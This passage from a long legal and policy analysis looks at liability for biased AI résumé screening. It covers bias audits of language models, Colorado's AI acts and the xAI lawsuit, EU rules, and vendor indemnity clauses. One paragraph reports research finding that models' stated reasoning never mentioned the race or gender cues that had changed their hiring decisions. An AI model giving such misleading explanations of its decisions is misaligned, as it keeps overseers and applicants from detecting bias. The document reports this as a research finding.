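Whether a developer should be held responsible for a biased ranker depends partly on whether the bias comes from the developer's model. Researchers often test for this by giving a model applications that are identical except for the names. In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three language models on 550 résumés. According to HR Dive, the models preferred white-associated names in 85% of cases and female-associated names in 11%. Many later audits found the opposite pattern.

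In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for real entry-level jobs. The applicants in each pair differed only in their names, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively white, and the model answered yes or no to a phone interview for each applicant.

The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, answered yes for white applicants 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the later models significantly favored white applicants, and nine significantly favored Black applicants, by as much as 3.01 points (Llama 3.1 8B). In a similar test of gender, GPT-3.5 Turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while ten of the other twelve models favored women. The largest gap was 5.80 points, for Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

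Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, also found that models slightly favored women and non-white candidates. They suspect this comes from post-training, the stage at which developers adjust a trained model's behavior, partly to correct its biases. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favored women when judging Japanese-style résumés in Japanese. These preferences still create legal risk for employers, because Title VII also protects men and white applicants.

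Other audits found more mixed results. An, Huang, Lin and Tai had five models score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100 and summarized the results in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). All five gave women higher scores, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored women about 0.45 points higher, although Gao and colleagues found that it favored men when it had to answer yes or no.

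These differences are small, but they can affect who passes a cutoff. About 35% of the résumés scored at least 80 with GPT-3.5 Turbo. At that cutoff, Black women were 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than white men, and Black men were 1.4 points less likely. If 35% of white men passed, the rates would be 33.6% for Black men and 36.7% for Black women, giving Black men an impact ratio of about 0.92. The effect of the name alone would not bring the ratio near 0.8.

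The task matters as well. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in a male and a female version for six racial or ethnic groups. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82% on average. Part of the gap came from words the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a smaller test of 300 résumés, they kept these words the same. A male name, title and pronoun still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

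A model can also treat individuals inconsistently even when its average results barely differ between groups. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million résumé summaries, varying the applicants' names. Average differences between groups were negligible, but in a small share of cases, changing the name noticeably changed how the model described the applicant's fit for the job. These changes did not consistently favor any group, so they might not support a disparate-impact claim, but an applicant could still lose an interview because of them.

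### Whether the bias comes from the model, the prompt or the vendor

Gao and colleagues used the same prompt for every model, so the differences they found came from the models. If a vendor replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with Llama 3.1 8B and changed nothing else, the racial gap would shift by about five points and reverse direction.

Changing the prompt can have an even larger effect. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found almost no bias when they used simple prompts that told models not to discriminate. They then kept those instructions but added details a real employer might include, such as its name, location and culture. The gap in interview rates for the model Mistral Small 24B rose from about 2 to 11 percentage points in favor of Black candidates. Across all their tests, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favored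 Black and female candidates. If the favored group's interview rate were 50%, a 12-point gap would mean an impact ratio of 0.76.

Karvonen and Marks could not reliably predict which details would cause bias. Asking three leading models to explain their reasoning before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The explanations did not reveal the bias either. For 63 résumés on which changing the applicant's apparent race or gender had changed one model's decision, none of the model's explanations mentioned either trait.

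The employer can contribute to the bias through its job posting. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models with published weights and found that postings with stereotypically masculine wording lowered women's scores. Wording that subtly signaled exclusion lowered non-white candidates' scores by more. But the experiments stated candidates' demographic traits, and the bias depended mainly on those labels, so the effect may be smaller with ordinary résumés.

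Removing names may not stop a general-purpose model from favoring some racial groups over others. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), by Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues at the vendor Eightfold, compared Eightfold's own model with nine general-purpose models on about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs, with names and contact details removed. A score at or above a model's median counted as a pass. The lowest impact ratio for any racial group ranged from 0.640 to 0.809 across the general-purpose models, compared with 0.957 for Eightfold's.

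Unlike the name tests, these ratios come from a test with names removed, so a gap may reflect differences in the candidates' experience, the models' use of details that stand in for race, or both. GPT-4o's lowest ratio, 0.774, compared Native American candidates with Asian candidates, but Black candidates passed 96% as often as white candidates. Eightfold was testing a product it sells and had trained on hiring data, while the general-purpose models received only a prompt. The study supports the idea that a vendor's choice of model matters, but it does not show how much a vendor could reduce bias by adapting a general-purpose model, because Eightfold's product was a separate model.

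Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) at Apple, in *Bias after Prompting*, looked more directly at what a model's users can change. They tested whether four models linked pronouns to stereotypical occupations, first without a task prompt and then with one. The pattern of bias across 40 occupations stayed almost the same, with correlations of at least 0.94, and no prompt-based method of correcting it worked consistently. But the amount of bias could change a lot, and in the largest Llama model tested, a simple prompt cut the average from 22% to 10%. The researchers did not test résumés, and a correlation does not prove that the original bias caused the later one.

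Together, these studies suggest that a product inherits certain tendencies from its model, but that the prompt strongly affects whether they appear and how large they are. In a lawsuit, experts could investigate this by running the same résumés through the vendor's prompt with several models, and then through the same model with several prompts. The model fees should be affordable. Anzenberg and colleagues paid $0.80 to $21 per 1,000 résumé-job pairs in 2025, so 50,000 scores would have cost about $40 to $1,050. However, the experts would need the vendor's prompt and access to the model version the vendor used at the time.

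### Whether the developer should answer for shared faults

The argument for making developers responsible is that many vendors may build on the same model. If that model treats applicants differently because of their names, each vendor has to discover the problem separately, while the developer could correct it once for everyone. Until it is corrected, applicants may encounter the same problem at one employer after another.

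The developer may also be the only company able to make the most effective correction. Karvonen and Marks found the patterns in a model's internal calculations that track race and gender, and neutralized them while the model ran. This method reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting they tested, with a small loss of general ability in some models. It requires access to the model's internals, so they could apply it only to models with published weights. A vendor using a hosted model would have to rely on the developer to apply it.

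The argument against holding developers liable is that they cannot foresee or test every use. A developer usually doesn't know who will apply, where the employer will set the cutoff or what the posting will ask for. If it were liable for every result, it might prohibit hiring uses, or allow them only for a few large vendors it can supervise. Karvonen and Marks agree that better prompts cannot make every use safe, because prompts and circumstances combine in too many ways. But they see this as a reason to correct the model itself, which is mainly an argument for involving the developer.

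Developers also can't easily call résumé screening an unforeseeable use when their own policies mention employment. It seems reasonable to expect a developer to test whether changing the name on a résumé changes its model's decisions across a range of realistic screening prompts, and to tell vendors what it finds. The developer can't reasonably be expected to predict the impact ratio for one warehouse's applicants. The vendor and employer are better placed to measure that, and they can stop using a model that performs badly.

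Existing American law does not divide responsibility between developers and deployers well. A developer that hosts a model could face an aiding-and-abetting claim if it learns too much about one customer, but could face no claim if it never checks for a fault that affects thousands of applicants. European law can instead treat a company that turns a general-purpose system into a hiring tool as that tool's provider.

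## State and European laws that give each party its own duties

In a discrimination lawsuit, a court decides who was responsible after a system has rejected someone. Some statutes are meant to divide responsibility earlier, by giving separate duties to the company that supplies a screening system and the company that uses it. Colorado enacted the first broad American law of this kind in 2024, then replaced it in 2026 with a much lighter one. The European Union's AI Act requires more of both companies, but lawmakers have postponed its rules for hiring and lending systems.

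### Colorado's original plan

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance and several other services. It required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination," meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact. It defined "developer" to include any company that built or substantially modified an AI system, so a vendor and a separate model developer could both qualify.

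A developer had to guard against risks it knew of or could reasonably foresee from the system's intended and contracted uses. It had to tell deployers what kind of data it had trained the system on, how it had tested for discrimination before release, and how to monitor the results. If its own testing or a credible report from a deployer showed that the system had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every deployer it knew of.

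Most deployers would have had to do the following:

1. Before using the system, set up a risk management program and complete an impact assessment. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose, its data, any foreseeable risk of discrimination and the steps taken to reduce that risk.
2. Before each decision, tell the applicant about the system.
3. After a rejection, give the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal with human review if that was technically feasible.
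4. At least once a year, repeat the assessment and check whether the system was causing discrimination. If it was, the deployer had 90 days to tell the attorney general.

Only the attorney general could enforce the act. A company that had followed the detailed rules would have had a rebuttable presumption that it used reasonable care, so the attorney general would have had to show that it was careless. A company also had a defense if it found and fixed a violation itself, for instance through an internal review, and otherwise followed a recognized risk management framework. Neither protection applied in other lawsuits, so an employer that had completed every assessment could still have lost a disparate-impact case brought by a rejected applicant.

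The act let deployers with fewer than fifty employees skip the risk program and the impact assessment if they used the system as the developer intended, did not train it on their own data, and passed on any assessment the developer had supplied. They still had to use reasonable care and notify applicants. This division was sensible because small employers usually can't assess a model, though they can notify applicants.

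### What the legislature kept

The duties were supposed to begin on February 1, 2026. Governor Jared Polis had signed the act despite "reservations," according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), and attempts to rewrite it failed in both the regular and special sessions of 2025. However, the start date moved to June 30, 2026, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape* (2026) notes.

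In May 2026 the Colorado General Assembly replaced the act with *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). The House passed the new bill 57-6, according to the legislature's page *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and Polis signed it on May 14. The vote on the 2024 bill had been 41-22. The new act covers technology that "materially influences" a decision, for example by scoring or ranking applicants. It exempts spreadsheets that need human analysis and don't use machine learning, a distinction similar to the one Judge Lin made in Mobley's case.

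| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Developer and deployer must each use reasonable care | None beyond existing discrimination law |
| What the developer tells the deployer | Uses, training data, known and foreseeable risks, and how it tested for discrimination | Uses, training data, known limitations and risks, instructions for monitoring and human review, and material updates |
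| How the deployer manages risk | Risk program, impact assessment and yearly review | No such duty, but it must keep records for three years |
| Notice before a decision | Required | Required, though a prominent public notice is enough |
| After a rejection | Reasons, correction and appeal | Within 30 days, a description of the system's role; on request, a way to correct data, and human review where commercially reasonable |
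| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days, for both companies | None |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only; until 2030, companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed |

The new act doesn't require anyone to measure disparities. The old one didn't prescribe an impact ratio either, but a deployer would have had trouble completing its yearly review without some measurement. A developer must now disclose only the risks it knows about, so a developer that has never tested its product by race or sex has less to disclose to its customers.

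Some of the remaining duties could still help applicants. On request, the deployer must identify the system and its developer, if the developer has supplied that information, so a rejected applicant could learn which vendor to sue. The definition of human review is also fairly demanding. The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision, consider the underlying evidence and not "default to the system output." Participants in the hiring experiment described earlier would often have failed that last requirement. But a deployer can refuse a review that is not commercially reasonable, and an employer with thousands of rejected applicants might try to rely on this.

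The attorney general has few resources to check any of this. For the first fiscal year, the legislature appropriated $46,190 to implement the act, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one full-time employee's time.

### Who is liable under the present version

Unlike the 2024 act, the 2026 act addresses liability directly. A developer or deployer "may be held liable" under Colorado's discrimination laws for a decision that the technology materially influenced. Courts must determine the relative fault of each.

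It is unclear whether this makes it easier to sue a vendor. The act gives private parties no new right to sue. The legislature's *Summary of IT and AI Legislation* (2026) describes developers as liable if they violate the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, which suggests that a plaintiff must first find a provision of that law that covers the vendor, such as its ban on aiding discrimination. A plaintiff could reasonably answer that the legislature would probably not have written rules for dividing fault with developers if developers were rarely proper defendants. No court has ruled on that argument, and the provision applies only to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027.

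Dividing fault will also be awkward in disparate-impact cases, because disparate impact does not require fault. The act gives no formula, so a court would need some other way to compare the two companies. The court could consider which company controlled the source of the disparity, what each knew, and whether each could have reduced it.

Suppose a court awards a rejected applicant $100,000 and finds the vendor 70% at fault for its model and the employer 30% at fault for its cutoff. If each company owes only its own share and the vendor is bankrupt, the applicant collects $30,000. Under joint and several liability, the applicant could collect the full $100,000 from the employer, which could then seek $70,000 from the vendor. The act does not create joint and several liability but leaves it available where existing law permits it, so older Colorado law will determine who bears the risk that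 one company can't pay.

A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for." This limit resembles the "as intended" condition in HUD's abandoned defense, but it protects the developer. The length of the list makes the limit harder to abuse, since a developer that advertised its product for ranking applicants probably could not disown that use in its contract. The deployer remains liable for its own acts, and neither company can cite the use of automated technology as a defense. The act also voids contract clauses that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination, with an exception that protects developers when a system is used in unintended ways.

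When a vendor builds a résumé ranker on another company's general-purpose model, the vendor is clearly a developer. The company that trained the model is also a developer if it marketed, configured or contracted for the model as part of such a product, but not if the vendor used the model in the product without that company's actual knowledge. This again gives model developers a reason not to ask what their customers are building. The act also exempts conversational systems that no one intends for decisions such as hiring, provided that a usage policy prohibits using their output to make those decisions. A policy like OpenAI's, which allows hiring uses with human review, would probably not qualify.

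The attorney general's rules may add to these duties. Byte Back (2026) reports that the August draft extended obligations to "midstream developers," which presumably include vendors that build on someone else's model.

### The lawsuit against Colorado and the federal campaign

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block the 2024 act, and two weeks later the federal government joined the case on xAI's side. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintentional disparities while exempting some discrimination meant to promote diversity. The government predicted that deployers would be "pressured to adjust their AI systems to eliminate the disparities" (quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *xAI v. Weiser*).

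This is the Office of Legal Counsel's argument against Title VII, applied to a state law, and it is open to similar objections. The 2024 act covered only unlawful differences, so a company would not have violated it just because its results differed between groups. The diversity exemption was also narrower than the Justice Department suggested. It covered using a system solely to widen a pool of applicants, and would not obviously have let an employer mark down white applicants. The objection to the duty of care was stronger, since a cautious deployer might well have adjusted its system before anyone knew whether a disparity was unlawful.

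The 2026 act contains neither the duty of care nor the exemption, so the government would have to challenge other provisions. A challenge to the new disclosure duties would more likely rest on freedom of speech, which xAI also invoked.

The lawsuit has already prevented enforcement. On April 27 the court approved an agreement that bars Colorado's attorney general from enforcing either act or opening an investigation until the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI must make that request within 28 days after the state adopts its final rules. If Colorado adopted them on December 15, 2026, for example, the request would be due by January 12, 2027, after the new act had taken effect. The court has no deadline for ruling. Even after it rules, the attorney general can't enforce the acts against violations that occurred before the ruling or within 14 days after it. As of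 November 16, the docket listed no request.

As of early December 2026, the 2024 act, read literally, seems to have been in force since June 30, but nobody can enforce it. The 2026 act will not replace the older duties until January 1, 2027, and nothing in its text suspends them before then. From January, the new notice and documentation duties will also be in force but unenforceable until the court rules. The rules on dividing fault are different because they apply in lawsuits under existing discrimination law, which the agreement does not mention.

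Businesses want a longer delay. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months after the final rules appear. The attorney general's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw objects that this promise is not binding. The Chamber's complaint about timing is fair, since the state may finish the rules only days before companies must follow them. However, the court's order already gives companies some of the time they want.

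The federal government's intervention was part of a wider campaign against state AI laws. After the Senate voted 99-1 in July 2025 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365 that December. According to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026), the order singled out Colorado's law and created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes the xAI case as apparently the government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) also connects the intervention to the administration's National AI Legislative Framework of March 2026.

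An executive order can't repeal a state law. Congress could override Colorado's law or a court could strike it down, but neither has happened. The campaign still seems to have influenced Colorado. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists it among the concerns that led the state to form the committee whose report recommended the lighter version.

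States that regulate AI through their ordinary civil rights laws are probably safer from federal preemption. Title VII expressly preserves state discrimination laws, except laws that require or permit something Title VII forbids. A federal statute aimed at state "AI laws" would need broad wording to displace a general ban on discrimination that also covers software.

### California, Connecticut, Illinois and Texas

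California used civil rights law. Its Civil Rights Council's employment regulations took effect on October 1, 2025. They define an employer's agent in the broad terms quoted earlier and specify that an agent's work can include screening applicants with an automated system. A vendor that fits the definition has the same duty as its customer not to discriminate.

The regulations make bias testing relevant evidence for either side, as Connecticut's SB 5 does, but do not require it. The absence of testing is also relevant, so a company can't safely assume that having no results is better than having bad ones. Employers must also keep data from automated systems for four years. Unlike Colorado's disclosure duties, these rules apply in lawsuits that applicants can bring themselves, so their effect doesn't depend on one official's budget or on whether enforcement is stayed. The main uncertainty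 is how much control over a vendor's work makes the vendor an agent.

California's separate rules on automated decisions under its privacy law also take effect on January 1, 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that many systems may fall outside these rules because the privacy law covers only certain businesses.

*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut's SB 5 now requires employers to disclose in mass-layoff notices whether the layoffs involved AI, in addition to the rules on testing and defenses described earlier. The disclosure may help workers understand why they lost their jobs, but it does little to divide responsibility for a biased model.

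An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in effect since January 1, 2026, bars employers from using AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion if the effect is discrimination against a protected group, regardless of intent. Employers may not use zip codes as a stand-in for protected traits, and they must tell people when they use AI for these decisions. The amendment creates no matching duty for vendors. An employer that bought a scoring model would need its vendor to say whether the model uses zip codes, but the amendment gives the employer no right to that information.

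Texas took nearly the opposite approach. Its AI law, also in force since January 1, 2026, applies to both developers and deployers but prohibits only developing or deploying a system with intent to discriminate unlawfully. A disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent, and only the attorney general can enforce the law. It would cover a vendor that deliberately designed its software to discriminate, but not one that carelessly trained a model that had the same effect. Texas employers can still face disparate-impact claims under the state's older employment law, so a deployer may be liable for a disparity that the developer had no duty under the AI law to prevent.

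### New York City's test of duties for employers alone

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, gives duties only to deployers. An employer that uses an automated employment decision tool must have had it independently audited for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results, including impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, and notify applicants at least ten business days before using the tool. The law does not require the employer to stop using a tool with a low impact ratio. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

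In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) tested compliance by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%).

These figures do not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some probably used no such tool, and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs, because the city's rules cover a tool only if it largely replaces human judgment or outweighs every other factor. An outsider can't tell these employers from those ignoring the law, which is why the researchers called the result "null compliance." An employer whose audit finds a low ratio also has a strong reason to conclude that its tool isn't covered, since publishing the result would give plaintiffs evidence.

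The Office of the New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 line did not reach the right department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one case of noncompliance, while the auditors found at least 17 instances of potential noncompliance when they reviewed the same companies.

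Comparing the two reviews is more informative than the students' search, because both teams checked the same companies. The comparison suggests that the department missed problems that a careful reviewer could see. But the auditors found only potential violations, and to confirm them, they too would have needed to know how each employer used its tool. The low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because an applicant who never received a notice would have no reason to suspect that a tool was used.

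It is hard to say how much of this failure comes from giving the duties only to employers, because a narrow definition and passive enforcement would weaken duties on vendors too. But employers often depend on vendors for the data an audit needs. The city's rules reduce this problem by letting several employers share an audit based on pooled data, provided that an employer already using the tool contributes its own data. A shared audit is cheaper, but as the pymetrics records showed, pooled results can look acceptable while individual positions have large disparities. An average would be less likely to hide these disparities if the law required vendors to publish results for each type of job and employers to check their own results.

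### Providers and deployers under the EU's AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a "provider" is a company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name. In hiring, this is usually the vendor. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include those that filter job applications, evaluate candidates, assess people's creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. They do not include ordinary tenant screening by private landlords.

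| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manages risks, examines its data for possible bias, and documents the system | Chooses trained people to oversee the system; employers inform workers before using it at work |
| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can oversee it | Gives those people the authority and support they need |
| Data | Uses training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative | Ensures the same of the input data it controls |
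| During use | Monitors performance, corrects faults and reports serious incidents | Follows the instructions, monitors the system, keeps its logs, and suspends use if it appears to pose a risk |
| Toward applicants | Supplies instructions that help the deployer explain results | Tells people about the system and, on request, explains its role in certain decisions that significantly affect them |

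This division more closely matches what each party controls than American law does. The provider has the data, so it must check for bias there, and the deployer must monitor what happens to its own applicants. Each must also give the other information. Under strict conditions, the provider may process sensitive data such as race when it has no other effective way to detect and correct bias.

The act has weak points too. Providers of hiring systems generally assess their own compliance, without an outside examiner. Ordinary private employers do not have to complete the "fundamental rights impact assessment" that the act requires of public bodies and of companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. Colorado's 2024 act would have required more of private employers in this respect. Companies that break the European rules for high-risk systems face fines of up to €15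 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the fines do not compensate applicants.

A deployer becomes a provider, with all of a provider's duties, if it does any of three things:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

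An employer that raises a cutoff within the range in the vendor's instructions remains a deployer. An employer that retrains the vendor's model on its own staff records may have modified the system substantially, unless the vendor planned for this in its original assessment. An employer that instructs a general-purpose chatbot to rank résumés probably becomes the provider of a hiring system, because the chatbot's maker did not build it for that purpose.

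When this happens, the original provider must normally give the new one the information and technical access it needs, unless it clearly stated that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. The developer of an underlying general-purpose model must already document the model's abilities and limits for companies that build on it. A vendor with engineers can use that documentation, but a shop with twenty employees that pastes résumés into a chatbot would acquire duties it could not realistically carry out and might not know it had. The rule correctly places duties on the company that chose the risky use, but prohibiting that use outright might be a more honest approach for deployers that small.

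The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in May to delay them, according to Goodwin's account of the Colorado law. The new date for hiring, credit and insurance systems is December 2, 2027. Systems on the market before the deadline are generally exempt from the provider rules until their design changes significantly. A vendor therefore has some reason to release a product early and avoid significant design changes, even those that would reduce its disparities.

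### Compensation under European law

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people harmed by AI systems claim compensation. Under the proposal, a court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. If the claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty, and that the breach had probably influenced the system's output, the court would have presumed that the breach caused that output. The claimant would still have had to show that the output caused the harm. The Commission gave discrimination in recruitment as an example of such harm.

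Such a presumption would have connected the AI Act's duties to private claims. An applicant could have pointed to a vendor's failure to examine its training data without having to show how that failure changed the applicant's own score. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so that October.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so a developer can be liable for a defect without having been at fault. National laws must apply it to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. But the directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of personal data. According to its preamble, discrimination and purely economic loss do not trigger liability by themselves. The directive therefore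 does not cover a defective hiring model that keeps someone from getting a job, unless the model also causes one of the listed harms.

Rejected applicants must rely mainly on the national equality laws that EU directives require, which usually apply to the employer. If an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. The EU's highest court held in *Meister* (2012) that a rejected applicant has no general right to see the hiring file, but that refusing to disclose anything can count against the employer. An employer that can't explain its vendor's score may have difficulty proving that it didn't discriminate, and the equality directives give it no right to make the vendor help.

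## How contracts and insurance move the cost

A court decides which company must compensate a rejected applicant, but that company may not bear the full cost. An employer that loses might recover some of the money from its vendor or its insurer. The applicant is not a party to those contracts, so a clause that limits what the vendor owes the employer does not limit what the vendor owes the applicant.

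A liable company can recover from another company in two main ways. An indemnity is a promise, usually in a contract, to cover another company's legal losses. Contribution is a liable company's right to make another liable company pay its share, and it exists only where a statute or court provides for it.

### What two vendors promise their customers

A customer that does not negotiate gets the vendor's published terms. HireVue's *Master Services Agreement* (2025) covers the company's video-interview and assessment products. Viventium's *AI, Automated Decision Technology, and Employment Compliance* (2026) covers AI features, including scoring and ranking, in the hiring software that Viventium and its affiliate Apploi sell. Two contracts are too few to show what is typical, but they show how the main clauses work together.

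A customer might first look for a compliance warranty, a promise that the product complies with the law. Neither HireVue nor Viventium promises in its terms that its product will not discriminate. HireVue promises only that its services will match its documentation, and if they don't, it will try to repair or replace them. Viventium expressly disclaims any warranty of non-discrimination.

HireVue's indemnity may not cover discrimination claims under Title VII. HireVue promises to cover a customer's losses from third-party claims to the extent that they arise from HireVue's own violation of "Applicable Law," which it defines as the laws that bind each company in its own business. If Title VII does not cover vendors, HireVue can't violate it, however biased its product is, and the indemnity pays nothing for a Title VII claim. To collect, an employer might have to prove that the law covers HireVue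 and that HireVue violated it, as Mobley is trying to prove about Workday.

In return, the customer must give HireVue a broader indemnity, covering claims that arise from the customer's hiring activities, its use of the services and its "Customer Configurations." Those configurations include settings that HireVue applies with the customer's approval, so an employer that accepts a cutoff HireVue recommends may have taken responsibility for it. Viventium's customers must cover claims related to their use of any AI feature, including allegations of disparate impact.

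HireVue caps its total liability, including under the indemnity, at the recurring annual fees the customer paid under the relevant order in the previous twelve months. The customer's liability has no matching cap.

Viventium's clauses on testing and data could make a disparity harder to find. The company makes its customers solely responsible for bias audits, but it does not have to give an auditor access to its systems, answer a questionnaire or calculate a customer's results. It can retrain a model without advance notice and leave the customer to test it again. It can also withhold material for a customer's risk assessment, possibly including an unfavorable bias test, if it decides that the material could create legal risk.

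HireVue offers customers any outside audit reports it has, but the promise appears in a section on data protection. Workday's *The Universal Framework* likewise describes auditors' reports on security controls. An employer cannot learn from such reports whether a product passes fewer women than men. HireVue also forbids customers to submit sensitive personal data without its written approval. Many privacy laws classify race and ethnicity as sensitive, so an employer may need HireVue's permission to supply the data used to calculate an impact ratio by race. Unless a customer changes the default setting, HireVue may delete interview data after two years, but California requires employers to keep data from automated systems for four years.

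### One judgment under the same contract

Suppose an employer paid a vendor $200,000 over the past year for a product that ranks applicants. Their contract has terms like HireVue's, so the vendor's liability to the employer is capped at $200,000. A court then awards a group of rejected applicants $2 million. Assume the vendor's model caused 70% of the loss and the employer's cutoff caused 30%.

If the applicants sued only the employer, it owes them the full $2 million. The vendor's share would be $1.4 million, but even if its indemnity applies, the vendor pays only $200,000 and the employer bears the other $1.8 million. If the vendor has not violated any law that applies to it, the employer bears the full $2 million.

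If the applicants sued only the vendor, the vendor owes them $2 million, because the cap applies only between the vendor and its customer. The vendor can then demand payment under the employer's uncapped indemnity, arguing that the whole claim arose from the employer's use of the product. The employer will answer that it promised to pay only "to the extent" that it caused the claim, which would limit its payment to $600,000. A court might also refuse to enforce the indemnity at all.

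| Company the applicants sue | How the indemnity applies | Employer's final cost | Vendor's final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Vendor's indemnity does not apply | $2,000,000 | $0 |
| Employer | Vendor's indemnity applies, up to the cap | $1,800,000 | $200,000 |
| Vendor | Employer's indemnity covers the whole claim | $2,000,000 | $0 |
| Vendor | Employer's indemnity covers its 30% share | $600,000 | $1,400,000 |
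| Vendor | Court refuses to enforce the employer's indemnity | $0 | $2,000,000 |

Even if courts enforce both indemnities according to each company's share, the employer pays three times as much when the applicants sue it instead of the vendor, though the contract and the facts are the same. The cap causes this difference because it limits what the vendor owes the employer but not what it owes the applicants.

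A judgment against a vendor could cover applicants to hundreds of employers. The vendor would have to work out how much of the loss each employer's settings caused before it could collect from any of them.

### Contribution without a contract

If the contract gives an employer no right to recover, Title VII does not provide one. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Northwest Airlines, Inc. v. Transport Workers* (1981), an airline owed back pay to female cabin attendants because it had paid them less than men. The airline had negotiated those wages with two unions, so it asked the unions to contribute to the cost. The Court assumed that the unions bore significant responsibility for the discrimination, but it held that neither Title VII nor the Equal Pay Act gives employers a right to contribution, and it declined to create one itself.

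An employer would have an even weaker argument for contribution from a vendor than from a union, since Title VII expressly covers unions and does not mention software vendors. An employer that loses a Title VII case alone therefore has no federal right to make its vendor share the cost, even if courts eventually accept the theory in Mobley that a vendor can be liable as the employer's agent. The Supreme Court's decision on contribution from unions did not concern a vendor's own contractual promise to pay.

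State discrimination laws differ on whether an employer can recover from others. Fitzpatrick (2010) notes that Michigan's highest court allowed contribution in a sex discrimination case, while Massachusetts' highest court left the question to the legislature. An Oklahoma appeals court let an employer seek indemnity from one of its own employees. An employer's right to recover from a vendor may therefore depend on whether the applicant sued under state or federal law.

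### Why courts disagree about indemnities

Courts have mostly considered indemnities for discrimination in cases about inaccessible buildings. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton*, disability groups sued the apartment company Archstone and its architect, Niles Bolton. Archstone settled for $1.4 million and tried to recover the money from the architect. In 2010 the Fourth Circuit held that the Fair Housing Act and the ADA barred this indemnity claim. The court reasoned, in a passage Maurer quotes, that an owner that can pass on its whole liability has less "incentive to ensure compliance with discrimination laws." It also rejected Archstone's contract and negligence claims because they were in effect claims for indemnity.

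In its petition to the Supreme Court, Archstone (2010) objected that it wanted only the costs caused by errors in the architect's plans. It also argued that indemnity is less troubling when a statute imposes liability without fault, because the company recovering the money may not have been careless. It pointed out that one federal appeals court had allowed indemnity claims for copyright infringement and another for patent infringement. On November 1, 2010, the justices declined to hear the case (docket for *Archstone Multifamily Series I Trust, et al., Petitioners v. Niles Bolton Associates*, 2010).

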